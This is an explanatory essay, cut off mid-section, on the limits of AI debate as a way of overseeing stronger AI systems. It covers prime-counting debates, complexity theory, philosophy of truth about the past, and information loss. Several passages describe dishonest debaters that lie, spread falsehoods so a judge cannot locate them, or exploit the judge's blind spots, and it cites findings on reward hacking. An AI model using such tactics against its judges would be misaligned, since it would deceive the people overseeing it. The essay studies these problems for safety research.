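# When a true answer has no supporting argument: the limits of AI debate

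## How debate is meant to reward the truth

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their trainers cannot check on their own. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards whichever system the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

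Through debate, a judge who can do little more than add, subtract and test a single number can determine how many prime numbers lie below some very large number. Finding that count would take a powerful computer a great deal of work, but the true answer has a supporting argument that the judge can follow to the end. Debate cannot settle whether a coin that the judge never saw landed heads or tails, because the true answer has no such argument.

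### The rules and the central claim

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner under simple instructions such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses, and each debater learns to maximize its chance of winning.

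The debates take place during training. Afterwards the system can give its answer without one. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, stressed in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript proves little by itself. The winning answer deserves trust only if the losing side played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. The hope is that correct answers will win, so that training on many debates produces a model that answers correctly.

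That hope rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they expect both debaters to be honest at the game's equilibria, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each would tell the truth as convincingly as it could and look for details the other had missed. Irving and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim but treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

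The claim compares lying with refuting a lie. It leaves out the task of getting the judge to accept something true, which recent training experiments suggest is harder to learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate within reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward. In one setting, a critic had to convince the judge of the true solution after the other debater had produced a flawed derivation. The critic's reward rose only slowly. Pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots was considerably easier to learn.

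An honest debater can sometimes win even when nobody can offer a positive argument for the true answer. If the judge can see a flaw in every false answer, the judge may reach the true one by elimination. This doesn't work for the unseen coin, because the judge can see no more of a flaw in "tails" than in "heads".

### Counting primes by halves

Primes are easy to count over a small range. *How Many Primes are There?*, an online introduction to the subject, gives four primes up to 10 and nine up to 25. The record table of primecount, a program that counts primes, gives 157,589,269,275,973,410,412,739,598 primes up to 10<sup>28</sup>, a result dated August 2020. A judge could not tell by looking whether that figure or one higher was correct.

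In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the judge doesn't have to count over the whole range of numbers. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. The two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The opponent names a false half, the first debater splits that half in turn, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can check.

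Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on research that an OpenAI team carried out in late 2019, use an example small enough to follow by hand. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their example stops once the quarrel has narrowed to the numbers between 5 and 10, but the same procedure runs on to the end:

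1. The dishonest debater splits its nine primes into five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The upper half is correct, so the honest debater objects to the lower one.
2. The five primes up to 10 become three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 are prime, so the objection falls on the range from 6 to 10.
3. The two primes from 6 to 10 become one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Since 7 is prime, the honest debater objects to the last pair.
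4. The dishonest debater must now say which of the two numbers is prime, and picks 9.
5. The judge divides 9 by 3.

The dishonest debater could have put the extra prime in a different part, but it could not have left it out, because the parts would then not have added up to its claimed total and the judge would have noticed. If a debater starts with the true total and splits it truthfully, every path its opponent might choose ends at a correct statement about one number, so telling the truth from the start is the best strategy.

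Ambiguous wording can still undermine the procedure. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater refers to primes "between 5 and 10" without saying whether the endpoints count. It could then shift the meaning later, depending on which half came under attack. The honest debater asks in advance, gets the answer "greater than 5 and at most 10", and can then hold its opponent to that definition.

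For large ranges, judging the debate takes far less computation than counting the primes. Each step halves the range, so a dispute over how many primes there are up to 10<sup>28</sup> narrows to a single number in about 93 steps. The judge does about 93 additions, one for each step, and tests one number for primality, which is quick even for a number of 28 digits. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes time roughly proportional to the square root of the range, or on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> operations for 10<sup>28</sup>.

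Irving and colleagues expect ordinary arguments to work the same way. Suppose two debaters are asked for the best place to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and replies about beaches, seasons and prices, and the debate follows one branch of it. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. In Barnes's description to Filan, one debater knows the whole tree while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent that is motivated to find a flaw ends at a sound leaf, the judge has reason to trust the parts of the tree that the debate did not reach.

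### How far the method reaches in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Such a judge can settle the problems it can compute for itself, a class called P. If one AI system may give the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to verify. Adding a second AI system lets the judge settle questions such as whether the first player in a game has a move that no reply can defeat. Each further round adds a layer to the question, as when a chess player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length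 of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it has to run.

The halving trick helps explain the result. Suppose a computation runs for 2<sup>50</sup> steps, more than a quadrillion, but its memory always fits on one page. One debater states what the page contains at the midpoint and at the end. The opponent picks the half that it says contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After fifty rounds, they disagree about a single step. To check it, the judge needs only the pages before and after that step and the rule for getting from one to the other.

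The trick has limits that matter for the coin. Irving and colleagues point out that it works only when each step of a computation determines the next. If every step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely result. The page must also be small enough to read. Barnes and colleagues note that when the memory is larger than the transcript, the honest debater may be unable to isolate the faulty half. They also explain why plain debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. A computer could solve any such game by checking every possible transcript in turn, using no more memory than a single transcript takes up. If debaters can question separate copies of their opponent that cannot see the later debate, the limit rises to a larger class, NEXP.

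More recently, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed how little the judge needs to read. In their setup, one debater writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other either accepts them all or points to one as wrong. The judge reads the location of the disputed operation, its stated result and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million operations, this comes to 23 bits, or yes-or-no entries. Their paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

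### Two assumptions

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory models the judge as "limited but free of error" and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In practice, the judge must be able to check the last step, and the debaters must be able to find the best move.

The first assumption can fail for ordinary human reasons. OpenAI's summary for lay readers, *AI safety via debate* (2018), warned that people might judge badly even after the debaters had narrowed the dispute as far as possible, because they were not clever enough or believed what they wanted to believe. Later evidence is mixed and depends on the kind of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, without its control for prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26%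 to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even a careful and unbiased judge needs something to check. Irving and colleagues make this point about questions that concern material too large to show a person, such as an enormous photograph of the sky. They propose letting debaters reveal small pieces of the material, provided that a revealed piece cannot be a lie. Without such a piece, they write, it is "impossible to usefully debate whether a coin flip is heads or tails". Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, later built this condition into a formal model in which the judge can run an experiment on the world before deciding.

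The second assumption is that the honest debater can find the false claim. In the prime debate, it must know at every split which half is false. If one entry among 10<sup>28</sup> were false and the debater could only guess, it would have to guess right 93 times in a row to reach that entry, a chance of about one in 10<sup>28</sup>. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so theorists have looked for rules that let an honest debater succeed with less of it.

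Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) go furthest, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They consider a claim that is true if most published papers in some field support it. Suppose a debater reports that two thirds of the papers do, when no more than half do. It must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supporting. An opponent that checks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching the lie. If the debater had instead reported 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false entry could have changed the answer, and the opponent might have had to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let the opponent win by showing that changing a few entries would reverse the conclusion.

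This progress concerns only the second assumption. Li and colleagues observe that all the earlier theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that can answer any question it is given, and their own protocol does the same. They prove that no protocol that treats judgement this way can do substantially better on the same problems. The oracle model fails for the unseen coin because the judge has no answer to give at the last step.

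### Sorting the questions that debate leaves open

A true answer can lack a usable argument for several reasons, and a remedy for one of them may be worthless for another.

A true answer may have no supporting argument because the evidence for it no longer exists. Suppose somebody tossed a coin in a Roman tavern and nobody recorded how it landed. The result is a lost fact, meaning that no surviving evidence favours the true answer over the false one. However capable the debaters are, they know no more about the result than the judge does, and an honest debater can only admit this.

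The debaters may also have seen evidence that the judge has not. If both debaters watch through a camera as a coin lands heads, and the judge cannot see the recording, the result is a hidden fact. The honest debater can report heads, but the dishonest debater can say "tails" just as fluently. Researchers often build experiments around this kind of gap, as Irving and colleagues did by letting debaters reveal only a few pixels of a picture. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates work in which the judge lacks decisive evidence from its own question of whether a critic helps a judge check an answer in fields where checking is possible. A good result on that question is little evidence that debate helps when the judge cannot see the coin.

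Tacit knowledge, which is reliable knowledge whose holder cannot state the reasons for it, is harder to fit into debate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data, and they regard debate as a check on the reasoning. A model trained on a million medical scans might recognise a tumour by its overall look without being able to break that look down into features. Barnes told Filan that debate extracts this sort of knowledge badly, or at best very inefficiently. A debater can assert that its rule of thumb worked on all the training data, but the judge would have to go back through the data to check, and do so again for each similar claim.

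Finally, an argument may exist but be too long for anyone to check. The prime count becomes such a case if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over long ones. Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater could exploit this by inflating the total slightly and spreading the excess over both halves, so that neither half looks wrong by more than the estimate's error. The honest debater knows the total is false but has to guess where to object. After enough splits, the excess in any one range is so small that the range they finally check will probably be correct.

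One test tells these cases apart: ask whether more rounds of debate, a more skilful judge or a new observation would help.

| Case | More rounds | A more skilful judge | A new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fact | No | No | No; every trace that could decide the matter has gone |
| Hidden fact | No | No | Yes, if the judge can see what the debaters saw |
| Tacit knowledge | No; the holder has no further reasons to give | Only one who has gained the same knowledge by experience | Yes, of how often the holder has been right before |
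| Argument too long to check | Yes in principle, given enough computing power | Yes, if the judge can take larger steps | Unnecessary |

Real questions do not always stay in one row. The coin on camera becomes a lost fact once the recording and every memory of it are gone. Barnes and colleagues found another mixed case when they tried a physics question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed beyond doubt what happens, so a judge allowed to watch them would have had the answer at once, without any argument. But neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why it happens. The team decided to avoid such questions because it did not expect debate to work when a debater had evidence but no explanation.

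Questions with no fact of the matter need separate treatment, because they have no true answer for debate to miss. Barnes and Christiano mention the sentence "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call either true or false when France has no king. They deal with such questions by having the judge decide which of two answers is better, without ruling on truth. Sometimes the problem is loose wording. Barnes and colleagues found that it made a second answer reasonable for several of their physics questions, and hoped that a more exact set-up would often leave only one.

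That repair may not work for questions of taste and value. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters can consult a correct answer. Lying therefore has to mean arguing against one's own belief rather than defending the wrong side. The experimenters measured what each model believed and then asked which position it preferred to defend, so they could compare models arguing for their own view with models arguing against it. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

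To a judge, a lost fact can look much like no fact at all, because in both cases the arguments run out with nothing decided. But a bystander in the Roman tavern could have settled the coin question by looking, while nobody could ever have settled whether the King of France was bald in a year when France had no king. So of these two debates, only the one about the coin can return a false answer.

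## Facts whose evidence no longer exists

A debate about the Roman coin can return a false answer only if there is still a fact about how the coin landed. Most people would say there obviously is. But some philosophers define truth by what people could find out, and such definitions don't easily account for past events that left no evidence.

### Peirce's buried secrets

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who founded pragmatism, defined truth in terms of investigation in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its conceivable practical effects. To call something hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He applied the same rule to truth by looking at what happens when people investigate. Scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods may get different figures at first, but the figures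 converge as the methods improve. Peirce concluded that a true opinion is one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever that opinion represents.

Peirce himself raised the objection that his definition seems to make the forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients unreal if nobody will ever form an opinion about them. He called these "buried secrets" and replied that nobody is entitled to declare a clear question unanswerable. He argued that a few years earlier, nobody would have said that people could learn what stars are made of when their light may have set out before the human race existed. He added that nobody could guess the results of another ten thousand years of science, or a billion.

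The starlight example does not fully support Peirce's claim, because the light had already reached the Earth and astronomers lacked only a way to read it. Unlimited research may help when nobody can yet read a trace, but not when the trace is gone.

Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, also finds a gap in the logic. Peirce's principle is that people would come to believe any true hypothesis if they inquired long enough and well enough. To defend it, Peirce needs a reason to expect that all secrets would turn up, not just that any given one might. Klemick takes a test case from the philosopher Cheryl Misak, the number of times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. It is reasonable to think that there was a number and to doubt that anyone will ever find it. Klemick's realist explanation is that the sneezes happened, which makes some statement about their number true whether or not anyone can discover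 it.

Klemick keeps one part of Peirce's view. When people start an inquiry, they assume that it has an answer they can reach, and Klemick reads Peirce as treating this assumption as a hope. Practical reasons can justify a hope where the evidence would not justify a belief. A historian who hopes to find a record of the coin toss may sensibly search an archive for it, but that hope is not evidence that the coin landed heads.

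### Dummett and the vanishing past

The British philosopher Michael Dummett came to the same problem from the theory of meaning. Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* follows his attempts to solve it. Dummett held that a statement is true only if something would justify asserting it, and that it is neither true nor false if nothing would justify asserting or denying it. In 1969 he reluctantly accepted the consequence that a statement about the past, if true at all, is true because of the memories and other traces that exist now.

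Moretti illustrates the consequence with a fossil that somebody finds, which makes the statement "A dinosaur was here" true. Once the fossil is lost and everyone has forgotten it, nothing makes the statement true, so the dinosaur's visit is no longer part of reality. Dummett found this repugnant. It also conflicts with how the present and past tenses are related. If "It's heads" was true when a drinker in the tavern said it, then "It was heads" should be true the next morning and in every later century, whatever happened to the drinker.

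In *Truth and the Past* (2004) and a 2005 article, Dummett tried to do better. One of his reasons came from a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg. Euler had proved that nobody could cross all of them without crossing at least one twice. Suppose an observer at each bridge sees the same walker cross it, leaves, and later reports the crossing without giving the time. Together, the reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge and so, by Euler's proof, crossed at least one twice. Yet nobody saw a second crossing, and the observers cannot verify one directly. Dummett concluded that truth must extend to what somebody could have verified at the time. He proposed that a statement about an observable event is true if an observer at the right place and time would have observed the event. This closely resembles the bystander test that separates the Roman coin from the bald King of France.

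Moretti argues that the past still vanishes. Dummett did not accept that there is always a definite answer to what an absent observer would have seen, because that would assume realism from the start. A claim about such an observer therefore needs grounds, and those can be lost too. Suppose you come home to find your parrot dead and its feathers in the cat's claws. You have good grounds for saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill it. Once you have tidied up, the cat has washed and everyone has forgotten, those grounds are gone, and the killing is no longer part of reality, just like the dinosaur. Moretti thinks Dummett could avoid this only by greatly idealising the observer's powers, up to omniscience, and doubts that he would have done so, because his theory concerned what beings with limited powers like ours can justify.

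A realist holds that "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" could be true even if there were no evidence for it. Anti-realists object that nobody has ever shown that they know a truth of this kind. Pataut, in *Realism, Modality and Truths about the Past*, grants that we cannot decide particular instances. We would need evidence to establish that Caesar crossed, and the case would then no longer be an example of truth without evidence. But realists would expect this difficulty too, so the lack of confirmed examples does not count against them.

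The realist account is more plausible because it doesn't imply that cleaning a carpet can erase a past event. The choice between the two accounts matters less for a debate judge, who has no evidence for a verdict of "tails" on either one. That verdict may be false if realism is right, and is neither true nor false if Dummett's 1969 view is right.

### How evidence perishes

If you drop a ball from any point on the rim of a bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, so someone who sees only the resting ball cannot tell where it started. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, takes this example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to show that an ordinary process can destroy information about its beginning.

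The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the universe's whole past from its exact present state and all its laws. Sober and Steel (2013) point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that deterministic laws are not enough for this, as the bowl shows. The laws must also be one-to-one, so that no two pasts lead to the same present.

The present can still be evidence about the past when the link between them is probabilistic. Under the Law of Likelihood, which Sober and Steel use, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities. In their example, a system that started in state 0 has a 96% chance of being in state 0 now, while one that started in state 1 has only a 2% chance. Finding it in state 0 favours a start in state 0 by 48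 to 1, well above the 8 to 1 that the statistician Richard Royall suggested as a threshold for strong evidence. The system may still be unlikely to have started in state 0. If the odds against that were 100 to 1 before the observation, the probability that it started there is now only about 32%.

When a fact is lost, this ratio is exactly 1 for all the surviving traces taken together. They would be just as probable if the coin had landed the other way.

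The data-processing inequality sets a limit on how information passes along a chain. It uses a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much you learn on average about one variable by observing another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero when X and Y are independent. Now suppose a distant cause D affects a later event P, which affects a present trace E, and D influences E only through P. Then I(E;D) can be no larger than I(P;D), which means the trace holds no more information about D than P did. A scribe who works from a damaged copy can guess at the missing words, but the new copy cannot contain more information about the original than the damaged one does.

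Debate adds links to such a chain. The coin toss leaves traces, the debaters learn from the traces, and the judge reads their transcript. If the debaters know about the toss only through those traces, the transcript cannot hold more information about it than the traces do. More rounds may help the judge understand the evidence but cannot add new evidence about the toss.

The inequality rules out a gain in information but does not show how fast information is lost. Sober and Steel use the Markov chain convergence theorem to find the rate. The theorem applies to a system with a finite number of states if the next state depends only on the present one, the chances of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the system does not run in a fixed cycle. In such a system, information about the starting state shrinks towards zero exponentially fast.

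Suppose a state is either yes or no and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Someone who sees only the end state can do no better than guess that the start was the same. If the current state matches the start with probability a, then after one more step that probability is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), because a match survives if nothing flips and a mismatch becomes a match if the state flips. This equals 0.1 + 0.8a, so each step shrinks the lead over 50% to 0.8 of its former size. The probability starts at 1, so after n steps the guess is right with probability (1 + 0.8<sup>n</sup>)/2.

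| Steps | Accuracy of the best guess | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 82% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 1.24 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 1.02 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 1.002 |

By Royall's threshold, the end state remains strong evidence for only one step. After 30 steps it is nearly worthless as evidence, so in this model the fact is lost for practical purposes, although it is not lost in the strict sense because the likelihood ratio never quite reaches 1.

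Some processes leave lasting evidence of the past. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size whose members each have trait A or trait B. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over permanently. Suppose that every member now has A. If A spread by chance alone, this outcome is 20 times as probable under the hypothesis that every member had A long ago as under the hypothesis that only 5% did, even after unlimited time.

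Natural selection changes the ratio. By Sober and Steel's formula, in a population of 100 it falls to about 2.4 if B was 10% less fit than A, because A would probably have spread even if it started out rare. It rises to more than 22,000 if B was 10% fitter. Darwin made a similar point about ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins are so useful in water that the resemblance is weak evidence of a common ancestor. Useless or harmful similarities are much better evidence.

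### Many traces of one event

The discussion so far has followed a single chain of causes from the past to the present. Carol Cleland, a philosopher who studies the historical sciences, stresses that most events start many chains. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, Cleland (2001) gives the example of a volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, pumice, basalt and gases. A geologist needs only a small part of this material to infer that the eruption happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because so many conditions have to be right. Cleland calls this contrast the asymmetry of overdetermination, a term from the philosopher David Lewis.

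The asymmetry explains why it is so hard to commit a perfect crime. The criminal leaves footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and has to remove each one separately, whereas a single earlier decision not to fire the gun would have prevented them all.

Historical scientists use this abundance by looking for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals do. Before 1980, the proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. Geologists then found large deposits of iridium, which is rare at the Earth's surface but common in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, in the rock layer from the end of the dinosaurs' era. They later found quartz deformed by a violent shock, in quantities that no known volcanic process could explain. This established that there had been an impact.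 Linking it to the extinction took further evidence that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly at about the same time.

Extra traces can help if they are independent. Suppose 100 chains start from one event and each runs through ten steps of the flipping process, so that each end state is right 55.4% of the time. If the chains flip independently, the majority is right about 86% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. But if 99 of the traces are copies of the first, like newspapers reprinting one agency report, the majority is right only 55.4% of the time.

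Sober and Steel describe the same effect in evolution. An ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two. For processes like the flipping state, mathematicians have worked out how much branching offsets the loss of information. With a flip probability of 0.1, the threshold is 1/0.8<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.6 successors per step. If every copy of the state had two successors at each step, some information about the start would survive however long the process ran.

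Abundant traces do not guarantee an answer to every question. Turner argued in 2005 that the historical sciences face many cases of "local underdetermination", in which two incompatible hypotheses fit all the current evidence equally well and neither is simpler or explains more. Accepted background theories give some reason to think that no future evidence will favor either one. This is a more modest worry than whether God created the world five minutes ago. It concerns particular questions that scientists might want to answer, such as how many tyrannosaurs were alive just before the asteroid hit.

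Cleland and Turner can both be right about the same event. An impact at the end of the dinosaurs' era is well established, but Turner notes that the evidence does not settle whether other geological processes contributed to the extinctions. Answering one question tends to raise finer ones, for which the evidence may be missing. *Overdetermination, underdetermination, and epistemic granularity in the historical sciences* (Malaterre, 2024) develops this into a general model in which a claim about the past can have more than enough evidence or too little, depending on how finely someone states it. In the same way, a historian may be able to show that Romans gambled in a certain tavern but not the result of any single throw.

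Turner therefore rejects both general optimism and general pessimism. How much information a process preserves is an empirical question that scientists have to answer case by case.

### The most that any procedure can achieve

However many traces survive, they set a limit on how often anyone can be right. Suppose that heads and tails were equally likely to begin with. Let P give the probability of each possible set of surviving traces if the coin landed heads, and let Q do the same for tails. Any fixed procedure, however elaborate, amounts to choosing a collection A of possible traces for which it will answer "heads". It answers correctly with probability

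½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is called the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when the traces always reveal the answer. So no procedure can be right more often than (1 + total variation distance)/2. Randomizing does not help, because a random mixture of procedures is right no more often than the best of them.

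For the flipping state, the distance is 0.8<sup>n</sup>, so guessing that the start matched the end reaches the limit. Using a hundred independent ten-step chains instead of one raises the distance from about 0.11 to about 0.72. For a lost fact, the distance is 0, so the limit is 50%.

The limit applies when the debaters have only the surviving traces to go on, so it does not cover facts that are merely hidden. A judge may still be right more than half the time if one answer was more likely from the start. If the coin was bent and landed heads 70% of the time, a judge who always says "heads" will be right 70% of the time, but no argument about this particular throw can improve on that.

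### Evidence that turned out to have survived

In practice, nobody can list every trace of an event, so people call a fact lost when they know of no way to recover it, and they are sometimes wrong. Peirce counted the lost books of the ancients among his buried secrets, but half a century earlier a scholar had recovered much of Cicero's *De re publica* from a palimpsest. A palimpsest is a manuscript whose original text someone imperfectly erased to reuse the pages.

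Turner made a similar mistake in 2005 and 2007, when he predicted that scientists would probably never learn what colour dinosaurs were. People had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but their understanding of fossilisation gave them reason to think the colours were permanently lost.

At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student studying the pigment in squid ink, had the idea of looking for pigment in fossils. In Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, he describes putting fossil feathers under an electron microscope and finding millions of sausage-shaped structures. His supervisor, Derek Briggs, replied that he and others had seen such structures for decades and had identified them as bacteria. Vinther thought they were melanosomes, the tiny bodies that hold pigment in feathers and skin.

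A banded feather from Brazil, more than 100 million years old, supported his interpretation. Images from the 2008 study, reproduced by the University of Bristol, show melanosomes lined up in the dark bands and only rock in the light ones. Bacteria would probably have spread across both kinds of band.

The shape and packing of melanosomes are related to colour in living birds, so palaeontologists could now use melanosomes to infer the colours of dinosaurs. In 2010 one team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Another team described *Anchiornis* as mostly grey and dark, with a reddish-brown crown and black-tipped white feathers on its limbs. Some details remain in dispute. Turner reports that one group concluded from melanosomes that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, while another analysed the chemistry of a whole feather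 and found that it was lighter, with black edges and tips.

The colours of these feathers were never strictly lost, because the evidence had survived. People had looked at it without recognising it. Vinther's technique brought scientists closer to the theoretical limit of what they could learn from the traces, but it did not change that limit, since the traces were the same as before.

Turner distinguishes a bet that present methods will not answer a question from a bet that no future method will. He should have made only the first bet about the colours, because nobody has ever worked them out using the methods available before 2008. Betting against all future methods is riskier, though he thinks some such bets are safe. Too few tyrannosaurs became fossils for the rocks to show how many were alive at a given moment, and he does not expect anyone to discover whether it rained on a particular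 spot 3,000 years ago.

Turner also warns that such bets can be self-fulfilling. If every scientist agrees that a question is hopeless, nobody develops the method that might have answered it. A debater that tells the judge a fact is lost is making the same kind of bet. It only needs to know the existing methods to say that none of them can recover the coin's result, but to say that no method ever will, it needs a reason to think that the traces are gone.

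## Facts the debaters know but cannot show to the judge

Both debaters know some hidden facts for certain, such as the result of the coin they watched on camera, so their accuracy does not depend on what traces survive. But the judge has not seen the recording and so cannot reward them for giving the right answer.

### A model of what the judge can check

Kovařík and Carey's model lets us prove this. It starts with a set of worlds, meaning all the ways things might be, and a prior probability for each. For the coin, two worlds are enough, H (it landed heads) and T (it landed tails), each with probability ½. The model also includes a question, the answers the debaters may give, and a number for how far each answer is from the truth in each world. For the coin, that number is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

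Finally, the judge has a list of experiments it can perform, which can narrow down the worlds it might be in. Looking at the coin would leave only H or only T. An experiment that gives the same result in both worlds rules out neither.

The debate then runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a world, and both debaters see which one it is.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments, within rules that say which arguments are allowed.
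4. The judge performs one experiment, which may depend on the transcript.
5. The transcript and the experiment's result determine the rewards, which add up to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. If the rewards are equal, chance decides.

The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero in every world and at every equilibrium. Every equilibrium has to meet this condition because training might settle on a bad one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses almost the same test, counting a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the answering system to the right answer on almost all questions.

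### Why telling the truth can only tie

Suppose every experiment gives the same result in H as in T. The debaters can choose from the same answers in both worlds, and they can make the same arguments because the rules refer only to the question, the answers and what the debaters have already said. The rewards depend on the transcript and the experiment's result, so each transcript earns the same rewards in both worlds. The debaters know which world they are in, but the game is the same in both and therefore has the same equilibria.

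Take any one of those equilibria and let the debaters play it in both worlds. If the outcome is "heads" with probability p, the expected error is 1 − p in H and p in T. With a fair coin, the average error is

½(1 − p) + ½p = ½.

The debate is therefore not truth-promoting. The proof holds for any number of rounds and any level of debater skill, so adding rounds or using more skilled debaters cannot help.

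Truth-telling can still be an equilibrium, but only if debaters would do just as well by lying. Let v be the average reward for answering "heads" against an opponent who answers "tails", when both then argue as well as they can and chance decides who speaks first. If v is positive, both debaters do best to answer "heads" in both worlds, and a debater who truthfully answered "tails" in T would lose on average. If v is negative, both do best to answer "tails". Debaters lose nothing by telling the truth only when v is exactly zero, and then they also lose nothing by always lying or always answering "heads".

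A tie like this is easily broken. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) studies senders whose preferences barely depend on the true state of the world. Such senders can communicate persuasively when the listener knows their preferences, but the communication is fragile if those preferences are even slightly private. A debater's slight, hidden preference for the word "tails" would be enough to break the tie over the coin. Barton also finds that communication can be robust when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the true state. A small aversion to lying would have this effect on a debater, and the judge would then hear the truth, but the aversion would have to come from some other part of the debater's training.

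The proof also assumes that a debater can say anything in T that it could say in H. Real debaters may be worse at lying than at telling the truth, and a judge could exploit the difference, but training rewards debaters for getting rid of it.

### When the truth limits what a debater can say

The judge can do much better if the truth limits which arguments each side can make. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. The politician has time to check only four examples from each.

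Both economists can easily produce four good examples, so the examples alone do not help the politician choose between them. The politician can instead pick which sets of four to favour at random and announce them in advance. The better-supplied economist can make 35,960 sets and the other only 70. If the politician favours about 0.45% of all sets, the first economist will have about 162 favoured sets on average, and the second will usually have none. A random table, also announced in advance, settles any contest between two favoured sets. With so many to choose from, the first economist can almost always find one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind picks the right economist more than 99.99% of the time.

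This accuracy depends on each economist knowing what arguments the other can produce. Otherwise the guarantee is weaker, and the error falls only in proportion to the ratio between the numbers of arguments available to them. In both cases, the politician relies on a difference between the two sides. The coin debate has no such difference, because "heads" and "tails" are equally easy to say in both worlds. If both sides have exactly the same arguments and are equally likely to be right, any rule for choosing between them will be wrong half the time.

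### One feature that nobody can show

Unlike in the coin example, the judge can often check some of the relevant facts, but not all of them. How much this helps depends on the question.

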